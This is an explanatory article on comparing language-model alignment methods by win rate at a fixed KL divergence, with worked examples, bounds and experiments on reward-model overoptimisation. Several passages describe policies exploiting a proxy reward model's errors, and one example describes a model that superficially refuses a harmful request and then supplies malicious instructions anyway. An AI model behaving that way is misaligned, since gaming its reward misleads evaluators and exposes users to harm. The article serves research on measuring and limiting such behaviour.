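# Comparing alignment methods by win rate at a fixed KL divergence from the reference policy

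## What the curve shows and why KL divergence is held fixed

Alignment, in the narrow technical sense, means changing how likely a trained language model is to give each response so that its responses better fit human preferences. Reinforcement learning does this by training the model on its own responses after a reward function has scored them. PPO and GRPO are two widely used algorithms for this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses that people have ranked, and needs no separate reward function. Best-of-n draws n responses from the model and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights.

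Researchers often compare alignment methods on a graph. The vertical axis shows win rate, the share of comparisons in which the tuned model's response beats the original model's, and the horizontal axis shows the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls it customary to compare methods by win rate at a certain KL divergence. The method with the higher win rate at the same divergence counts as better. This comparison only makes sense if a larger divergence is undesirable, which is less settled than the common practice suggests.

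### The quantities on the two axes

A language model is a policy $\pi(y|x)$ that assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed starting model, and the aligned policy $\pi$ is the distribution of responses that an alignment method produces from it. Best-of-n also produces an aligned policy, even though it changes no weights, because picking the best of several sampled responses makes some more frequent and others rarer.

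A reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each response a number. A judge decides which of two responses is better, and may be a person, another language model, or a reward function that prefers the higher score. When a reward function is the judge, the win rate on a prompt is

$$W(\pi) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big),$$

where $y$ comes from the aligned policy and $z$ from the reference policy. Ties count as half, so the reference policy scores exactly 0.5 against itself. The KL divergence is

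$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

the average, over responses from the aligned policy, of the log of how much more likely each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a whole response the log ratio is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so 10 nats spread over a 200-token response is 0.05 nats per token. Researchers then average both quantities over a set of prompts.

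Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, poor, fair and good, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The fair response beats the poor one and ties with itself, so if a tie counts as half a win, its win rate against a random reference response is 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the poor response and 0.95 for the good one. These values are the responses' calibrated rewards, and Beirami and colleagues proved that a policy's win rate against the reference policy is its average calibrated reward.

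Two aligned policies can have the same win rate but different KL divergences. Policy A gives the three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Its win rate is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.66, and its KL divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.20 nats. Policy B raises only the good response's probability, to 0.42, and shrinks the other two in proportion, to about 0.32 and 0.26. Its win rate is also 0.66, but its KL divergence is 0.35 nats. A table of win rates would show a tie, but the graph also shows that policy A reaches that win rate with a little over half the KL divergence.

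### The objective and its solution

Most alignment methods aim, directly or indirectly, at one objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control from the 2000s. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to language models. The experimenters trained with PPO, added the penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from the reference, and either held β constant or adjusted it during training to reach a target KL divergence.

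The objective has an exact solution, an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add to one. Every response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a one-line proof for bounded rewards. If one substitutes $\pi^*$ into the definition of KL divergence and rearranges, the objective for any policy becomes

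$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative everywhere else, so the tilted policy is the only optimum.

Also, no policy with the same KL divergence or less can have a higher average reward, because it would then have a higher $J$. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) treat the KL divergence as a budget. Maximising reward within a KL budget is equivalent to maximising reward minus a KL penalty, so solving the penalised problem for every β gives the frontier, which is the highest possible reward at each budget. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) applies the same constrained problem to methods that select among responses at generation time without changing the weights.

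With the calibrated reward as $r$, the three-response example traces this frontier:

| β | Probabilities (poor, fair, good) | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38, 0.47, 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.26, 0.52, 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.11, 0.53, 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 0.125 | 0.01, 0.35, 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| near 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.30 | 0.95 |

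The win rate rises more slowly as KL divergence increases. The first 0.13 nats add 13 percentage points, while the last 1.2 nats add fewer than ten. At 0.35 nats, the frontier win rate is about 0.71, so policy B is five points below the best win rate achievable at its KL divergence. Policy A is almost on the frontier.

### Why each method gives a curve

Training a real model rarely reaches the optimum, but every method has some setting that moves it along the horizontal axis. In best-of-n the setting is n. In reinforcement learning and DPO it is β, a target KL divergence, or when training stops. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran PPO with four KL targets and DPO with four values of β, and evaluated each run after every 100 training steps. In the graphs of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, each point for PPO, GRPO or DPO is a saved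 checkpoint, and each point for best-of-n is a value of n.

Comparing a single point from each method therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of its setting. If one team's PPO model wins 75% of comparisons and another team's DPO model wins 70%, the PPO model may have scored higher only because it moved further from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues argue for reading reward and KL divergence together because a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement.

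KL divergence is a more natural quantity to match than β because it does not depend on the units of reward. The coefficient β is in those units, so doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, and a β of 0.1 can lead to different KL divergences under two reward functions. Even with the same β and the same reward, two methods can stop at different KL divergences because neither optimises perfectly.

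A vertical line on the graph at a chosen KL divergence shows each method's win rate there, and a horizontal line at a chosen win rate shows the KL divergence each method needs to reach it. If one curve lies above another throughout, the ranking is the same at every KL divergence, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the divergence chosen. Suppose one method has a win rate of 70% at 2 nats and 75% at 10 nats, while another has 65% at 2 nats and 82% at 10 nats. The first is better for someone who wants to stay near the reference policy, and the second is better for someone who can accept a divergence of 10 nats. Reporting win rates at only one of these divergences would hide the change in ranking.

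A curve covers only the KL range that was tested, so if a method's runs stop at 5 nats, its win rate at 10 nats is unknown. The curve also depends on how thoroughly the method was tuned. Monteiro Paes and colleagues swept many settings for the training methods and reported the best run of each, which is fair to the methods, but a user with one training run may do worse.

### Two reasons for treating KL as a cost

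One reason to keep KL divergence small is to preserve what the model could already do. Beirami and colleagues write that a small divergence implies that the aligned policy largely keeps the reference policy's capabilities, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues call KL a proxy for how much general capability remains. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when β is zero, the objective does not depend on the starting model, so nothing discourages training from erasing what the model had learned, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Rafailov and colleagues add that an unpenalised policy can also lose variety by collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

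The other reason is that the reward can be wrong. Methods usually optimise a proxy reward, which is learned from a limited number of human judgements and may differ from the gold reward, the score that evaluators treat as the truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty is used because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate.

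Part of both claims follows from the definition of KL divergence. Take any property that a response may have, such as containing a correct answer or triggering a flaw in the reward model. Let $q$ be the share of reference responses with that property and $p$ the share of aligned responses. Then

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If 1% of reference responses exploit a flaw, a policy within 0.1 nats can raise that share to about 8% at most, while a policy at 1.6 nats can raise it to half. If 90% of reference responses are correct, 0.1 nats guarantees that at least 74% remain correct, but above 2.3 nats the inequality no longer guarantees that any do. A KL limit therefore gives strong protection at tenths of a nat and almost none at several nats per response. Rafailov and colleagues used PPO targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats.

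*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a sharper result for reward errors. Let ε be the rate at which the proxy and gold rewards disagree about pairs of reference responses. If the aligned policy makes no response more than M times as likely as before, its win rates under the two rewards differ by at most about M times ε. This is good support for the idea that staying close to the reference policy limits exploitation. But M is the largest probability ratio, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a policy can have a modest KL divergence even if a few responses have become far more likely.

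The claim about abilities has another gap, because researchers measure KL divergence on a particular set of prompts, typically the ones they use for alignment or evaluation. A small value on requests for summaries doesn't limit how much the model's arithmetic has changed. The evidence usually offered for the claim is also indirect. Of the four papers that Beirami and colleagues cite for it, the three experimental ones study the exploitation of reward models, and only the fourth, a theoretical paper, directly addresses whether capabilities are preserved. Whether abilities decline as KL grows still has to be measured.

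Practitioners also disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several projects that argue for dropping it when training models to reason step by step, on the grounds that such models naturally move far from their starting point. Its own experiments kept the penalty, for stability and to preserve variety in the outputs. They also reset the reference policy from time to time, because the penalty had begun to dominate the training signal and updates were shrinking. After a reset, the KL divergence in the training objective is the distance from a recent reference, so anyone plotting a comparison graph has to measure the distance from the original model separately.

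### Win rate or expected reward on the vertical axis

Some graphs put the average reward on the vertical axis instead of the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue for the win rate based on the form of preference data, which consist of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. They set two conditions that an evaluation must meet to respect such data. First, in the simplest case, with one fixed prompt and one fixed response on each side, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. Second, the score must weight cases by how often they occur. If a model behaves like model 1 on 30% of draws and like model 2 on the rest, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the only evaluations that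 meet both conditions are win rates, up to an increasing transformation of each preference probability.

Average reward passes this test under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference between their rewards. This is a strong assumption. For example, it implies that if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A beats C with probability 0.78, which may not hold for real judges. Sriraman and Block reach a similar position by arguing that if people only compare responses, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. Best-of-n needs only the ordering, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which responses it picks.

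In the three-response example, policies A and B tie on win rate, but which one has the higher average reward depends on the reward values, even when the ranking of the responses stays the same. With rewards of 0, 1 and 10 for the poor, fair and good responses, policy B averages 4.46 and policy A averages 2.6. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2, policy A averages 0.84 and policy B averages 0.76.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that a ranking of responses may not provide enough information. In their example, a model superficially refuses a harmful request, then supplies the malicious instructions anyway. This response may well win a pairwise comparison against one that supplies the instructions directly, but it is still unacceptable. A model could therefore reach a high win rate against an unsafe reference policy while remaining unsafe. They prefer average reward because its size can be meaningful,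 especially when the reward comes from a rubric with explicit criteria.

The objection is sound, but average reward answers it only if the size of a reward difference is meaningful. As they acknowledge, reward models trained in the usual way, on pairwise comparisons under the Bradley-Terry assumption, capture which response is better but not by how much. The reward model in their safety experiment was also trained on pairwise preferences. For a safety property, the share of responses that a judge finds unacceptable would address the problem more directly than either average reward or win rate. For general quality, where a score of 3.2 has no clear meaning, win rate is easier to defend. When responses are either right or wrong, the choice hardly matters because average reward and win rate differ only by a rescaling.

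### When the opponent is a third model

So far the opponent has been the reference policy. Every curve therefore starts at 0.5 at zero KL, and its height directly measures improvement. Many evaluations use another opponent. Rafailov and colleagues compared their models' summaries with human-written ones, so a 50% win rate meant parity with the human writers. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, compares every model with one fixed strong model.

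When the opponent is a third model, the curve starts at the reference policy's win rate against that model. Each response is now valued by its chance of beating the third model's responses, which can change how policies rank even when the judge is perfectly consistent. For example, policy A wins 50% and policy B 55% against an opponent that always gives the fair response, but A wins 90% and B 84% against one that always gives the poor response. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley-Terry assumption and without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the win rate against one opponent maximises it against all of them. When the assumption fails, the best policy in general depends on the opponent.

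Theoretical guarantees also weaken. Sriraman and Block extend their results on best-of-n to an arbitrary opponent, provided the opponent gives no response more than L times as often as the reference policy does. The part of their bound that comes from reward errors grows by a factor of L. L could be huge when the opponent is a strong commercial model and the reference policy is a small model, because the stronger model writes long responses that the smaller one would almost never produce.

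The strength of the opponent also affects how informative each comparison is. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the common opponent on 750 prompts, and checked the resulting rankings against one built from all pairwise comparisons. A middling model, Gemma 3 27B, gave a rank correlation of 0.957, while the strongest, OpenAI's o3, gave 0.818. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every rival, so those prompts could not separate the rivals from each other. Weak opponents caused the same problem by losing too often. The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The same problem should occur at the right-hand end of a win-rate curve. Once two aligned policies both beat the reference policy 95% of the time, most comparisons with it no longer distinguish them, and comparing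 the two directly would be more informative.

Judges can also be inconsistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, cycles appeared on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the three models compared. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they appeared on 21% to 23%. Averaging over instructions removed the cycles between whole models, but rankings still changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every pair of models raised the ranking's correlation (Kendall's) with that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.82 to 0.86.

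## PPO and best-of-n scored by a gold reward model

A reliable curve needs many judgements at every KL divergence, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Their curves clearly show overoptimisation, with the proxy reward still rising past a certain KL divergence while the gold reward falls. The same experiment led them to warn against using KL to compare different methods, although comparisons at equal KL became customary.

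### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues used the gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against each proxy. The gold reward model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

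PPO ran without a KL penalty in all but one set of experiments. The best-of-n KL values came from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which can overstate the true divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it accurately predicted new data up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

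### The two fitted laws

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Each method has its own α and β, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. The α term raises the gold reward, and the β term lowers it as the proxy's errors accumulate. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. For PPO, a single α fitted every proxy size.

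Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the gold reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak. For PPO, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, where the reward is βd.

Suppose best-of-n has α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, while PPO has α = 0.45 and β = 0.15. These coefficients are illustrative, not fitted. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5 for best-of-n, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, and at d = e² ≈ 7.4 for PPO, where it is about 55 nats.

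| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.11 |

Best-of-n has a higher gold reward than PPO at every KL divergence below about 11 nats, after which PPO's is higher. But anyone who can measure the gold reward would stop increasing n once the reward peaks, keeping it at 1.00 for any larger KL limit. PPO would then overtake best-of-n only at about 19 nats. Best-of-n would also need roughly 150,000 samples per prompt to reach 11 nats, and about 10²⁴ to reach 55.

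The PPO law has a flaw near zero, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and tried alternatives with a finite slope. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made the law extrapolate much worse, and a power law needed an additional parameter.

### PPO needs more KL for the same gain

In the example, PPO needs about 3 nats to match what best-of-n gains with 1, and about 15 to match what best-of-n gains with 4. In the real curves, PPO also needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. The best-of-n formula can only overstate KL, so correcting it would widen the gap. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites later experiments in which best-of-n often beat KL-penalised reinforcement learning when win rate was on the vertical axis.

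Gao and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. Best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's own responses, so its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the policy the previous update produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The difference shrank when proxy reward replaced KL on the horizontal axis. At first PPO still needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward is therefore a better measure than KL of how much each method has optimized. However, comparing methods this way only works when they share a reward model, which rules out DPO.

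In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty's effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. Gao and colleagues tested one combination of policy and reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters, and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their result is good evidence that a penalty does not always improve the gold reward at a given KL, but it does not rule out an improvement in other settings.

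A newer experiment also found no benefit from strong regularisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using a version of DPO that collects fresh responses and preferences during training. They computed Elo ratings from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge's comparisons of the stories. Lowering the DPO coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122, while the recorded KL divergence at the peak rose from 0.06 to 0.89. One would expect this on the rising part of an overoptimisation curve, but Raychev and colleagues decline to draw a KL frontier because the surviving KL values had been smoothed.

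Their work also shows why a gold judge's verdict is not conclusive. The gold judge favoured policies trained with judges that answer directly over those trained with judges that reason first. But when they had a different Qwen3 model compare outputs from two of those settings, the policy trained with the direct-answering judge won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Gao and colleagues likewise note that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

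### A measure of effort or a measure of cost

The idea that KL measures effort comes from the mathematics of selection. If a method keeps drawing responses from the reference policy until one falls in some acceptable set, the KL divergence is minus the log of the set's probability. Accepting one response in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, and a stricter standard gives a larger one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes KL divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place, but warns that "not all nats are equal". In a forum discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, its authors said they used KL mostly because earlier work did.

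Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. It works well within one method, where the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. They argue that it fails across methods because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. In the 2023 conference version, they weakened the claim that changes unrelated to the reward exist to a claim that they may exist.

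A simple example shows why the stronger wording was correct. Suppose a reference policy uses British spelling in 10% of its responses, independently of their content, and the reward ignores spelling. A method that makes the policy always use British spelling adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence and nothing to the reward. Using KL to measure optimisation would therefore overstate how much this method had optimised the reward.

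But a comparison at equal KL can treat KL as undesirable in itself rather than as a measure of effort. The 2.3 nats are then a reason to rank the method lower, because it moved the policy further from the reference without improving the responses. On this view, PPO's large KL divergence is a finding about PPO, not a defect of the graph. This argument holds only if KL divergence really is undesirable. A change of spelling does no obvious harm, so ranking a method lower for the 2.3 nats it adds is hard to justify unless KL also tracks something that matters.

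The experiment weakens one of the two usual reasons for preferring a low KL, which is that a policy far from the reference is more likely to exploit the reward model's errors. In the worked example, best-of-n begins to overoptimise at 6.25 nats, while PPO can keep improving until 55 nats, so policies at the same KL can differ in their risk of overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) supports this with a method that restricts the policy to the region where the reward model makes valid predictions. The method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than those at which an ordinary KL penalty failed.

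Penalizing KL can also count the same harm twice. If people or a trustworthy gold model judge the responses, exploitation of the proxy already lowers the curve, so a KL limit isn't needed to account for it. The main reason left to penalize KL is to preserve what the reference policy could do.

### The square-root bound on reward gain

Whatever KL measures, it limits how much reward any method can gain. The limit follows from the penalised objective and its exact solution. Write t for the penalty coefficient, K for the KL divergence and μ for the reference policy's average reward. No policy can exceed the optimum of the penalised objective, so for every positive t,

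$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \;\le\; tK + t\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r-\mu)/t}\right].$$

Now assume that the reward under the reference policy is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The last term is then at most σ²/2t. The right-hand side becomes tK + σ²/2t, which is smallest at t = σ/√(2K), and this gives

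$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves this bound for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and stresses that no better algorithm can exceed it. Doubling the maximum gain takes four times the KL divergence. If rewards are exactly normal, the exponentially tilted policy reaches the bound, so it can gain two standard deviations at 2 nats and four at 8 nats. For win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most one half, so a policy at 0.1 nats can win at most 72% of comparisons. Above half a nat, this simple bound exceeds 100%, and the exact limit is tighter.

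The bound explains why d is a natural coordinate for these curves. It also confirms that the PPO law must fail near d = 0, where the law would imply larger gains than the bound allows. The bound does not explain why the gold reward falls, and Mroueh derives a decline only by assuming that the proxy increasingly overestimates the gold reward as the policy moves away from the reference.

The bound does not hold when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that a reference response has a reward above t is 1/t², so that one response in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that raises the share of those responses to 0.36% can have a KL divergence from the reference of less than 0.1 nats, yet its average reward rises by more than 3,600. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes how a policy can get a very high proxy reward this way with almost no gain in true quality. A bounded or light-tailed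 reward function prevents this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalises extreme probability ratios more heavily. Win rates cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot grow like this, which is another argument for putting them on the vertical axis.

Human ratings follow the square-root pattern too, at least close to the reference. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that along the exponential tilt of a proxy, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

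$$A\sqrt{K} + BK,$$

which has the same shape as the best-of-n law. The coefficient A is √2 times the standard deviation of the human ratings times their correlation with the proxy. It is therefore the slope of the square-root bound, reduced by the proxy's inaccuracy. The sign of B depends on how good the highest-scoring responses really are.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in several sets of human-rated texts and predicted the gain on the rest. On a set of rated summaries, the average gain at 0.1 nats was 0.215 rating points. The typical prediction error was 0.031 with A alone and 0.017 with both A and B. The main tests went only up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 is at about 0.19 nats, so these results do not show where human ratings would peak. Choi and colleagues also trained a small model with DPO and scored it with a separate reward model. The DPO model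 achieved about half the gain of the ideal tilt at the same KL divergence.

### How much preference data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. They found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows like

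$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

The K part is the square-root bound. The M part comes from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM are relevant on average. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The largest of 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when both K and the amount of relevant data are large.

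The recommended KL budget grows like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to the budget. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 11%.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the responses. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they applied best-of-n and a reweighting that approximates the exponential tilt, and recorded each proxy's peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

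The 97% to 99% fit reported in the abstract covers only the noiseless labels. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit was 94.7% to 96.3%. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as its square root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. This is unsurprising, because the two are nearly linear functions of each other over the tested range. For the larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, the square root fit better. The experiments are strong evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but weaker evidence for the exact form.

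The advice about the budget has less support than the law. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The fraction p is unknown for real prompts, so the rule gives the rate at which a budget should grow but not where it should start. With p = 1, it would allow 12.6 nats for the largest dataset, while best-of-8,192 reaches only 8. The model also has no overoptimisation. Its proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so raising the budget above log(pM) neither raises nor lowers the expected gold reward. Real proxies are worse, which is why the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down instead of just flattening. The experiments also did not train any policy by reinforcement learning, so we don't yet know whether the rule suits PPO, which in the 2022 experiment could use far more KL than best-of-n before its gold reward fell.

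## DPO and reinforcement learning compared at equal KL

Best-of-n only needs more sampled responses to reach a new point on its curve, while DPO and reinforcement learning need a training run for every setting. Their curves therefore have fewer points, and each point is subject to noise from the prompts, the judge and the run itself. Three comparisons published between 2023 and 2026 ranked different methods first, partly because of how the experimenters built the curves.

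### Building a curve from training runs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one starting model as the reference policy, and a set of prompts that no method trains on.
2. Train each method several times with different values of β or of the KL target, and with different learning rates if there is enough computing power. Save checkpoints along the way.
3. Sample a response to every held-out prompt from each checkpoint.
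4. Have the judge compare these responses with the opponent's, and estimate the checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference policy.
5. Plot each checkpoint as a point. The frontier at a given KL budget is the highest win rate among the points at or below that budget.

A frontier defined this way never falls as the KL budget grows, because a budget of 20 nats also permits a checkpoint at 5 nats. It can therefore differ from a line that joins the checkpoints in order of KL, which can fall once further training starts to lower a method's win rate.

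Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, followed this procedure on a large scale. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of preference pairs. They did 63 runs, one for each combination of three methods, three model sizes and seven values of β. Each run had four intermediate checkpoints and a final one, giving 315 points in total. They measured win rate and KL on 256 held-out prompts.

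### Noise, tuning and selection

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If two methods each have that error, a gap of less than about 9 points between them could be due to chance, although using the same prompts for both cancels some of the noise. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 held-out responses, which lowers the standard error to about 1.2 points for win rates near 84%.

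More prompts do not remove the variation between training runs. He and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue responses. The standard deviation of the win rate across seeds was 0.5 points for DPO, 1.9 for GRPO and 3.0 for PPO. The 63 summarisation runs had one seed each, so small differences between neighbouring points mean little. Errors in the KL estimate also affect the comparison. An error of half a nat shifts it by 2.5 points where the win rate rises 5 points per nat.

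The judge also introduces errors. In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. People preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary but only 47% when they didn't, so the wording changed which method ranked higher. Purely random errors preserve the order but shrink the gap, so the experimenter needs more prompts to detect it. For example, if a judge picks the wrong response 20% of the time, true win rates of 70% and 80% become 62% and 68%. A systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, can reverse the order.

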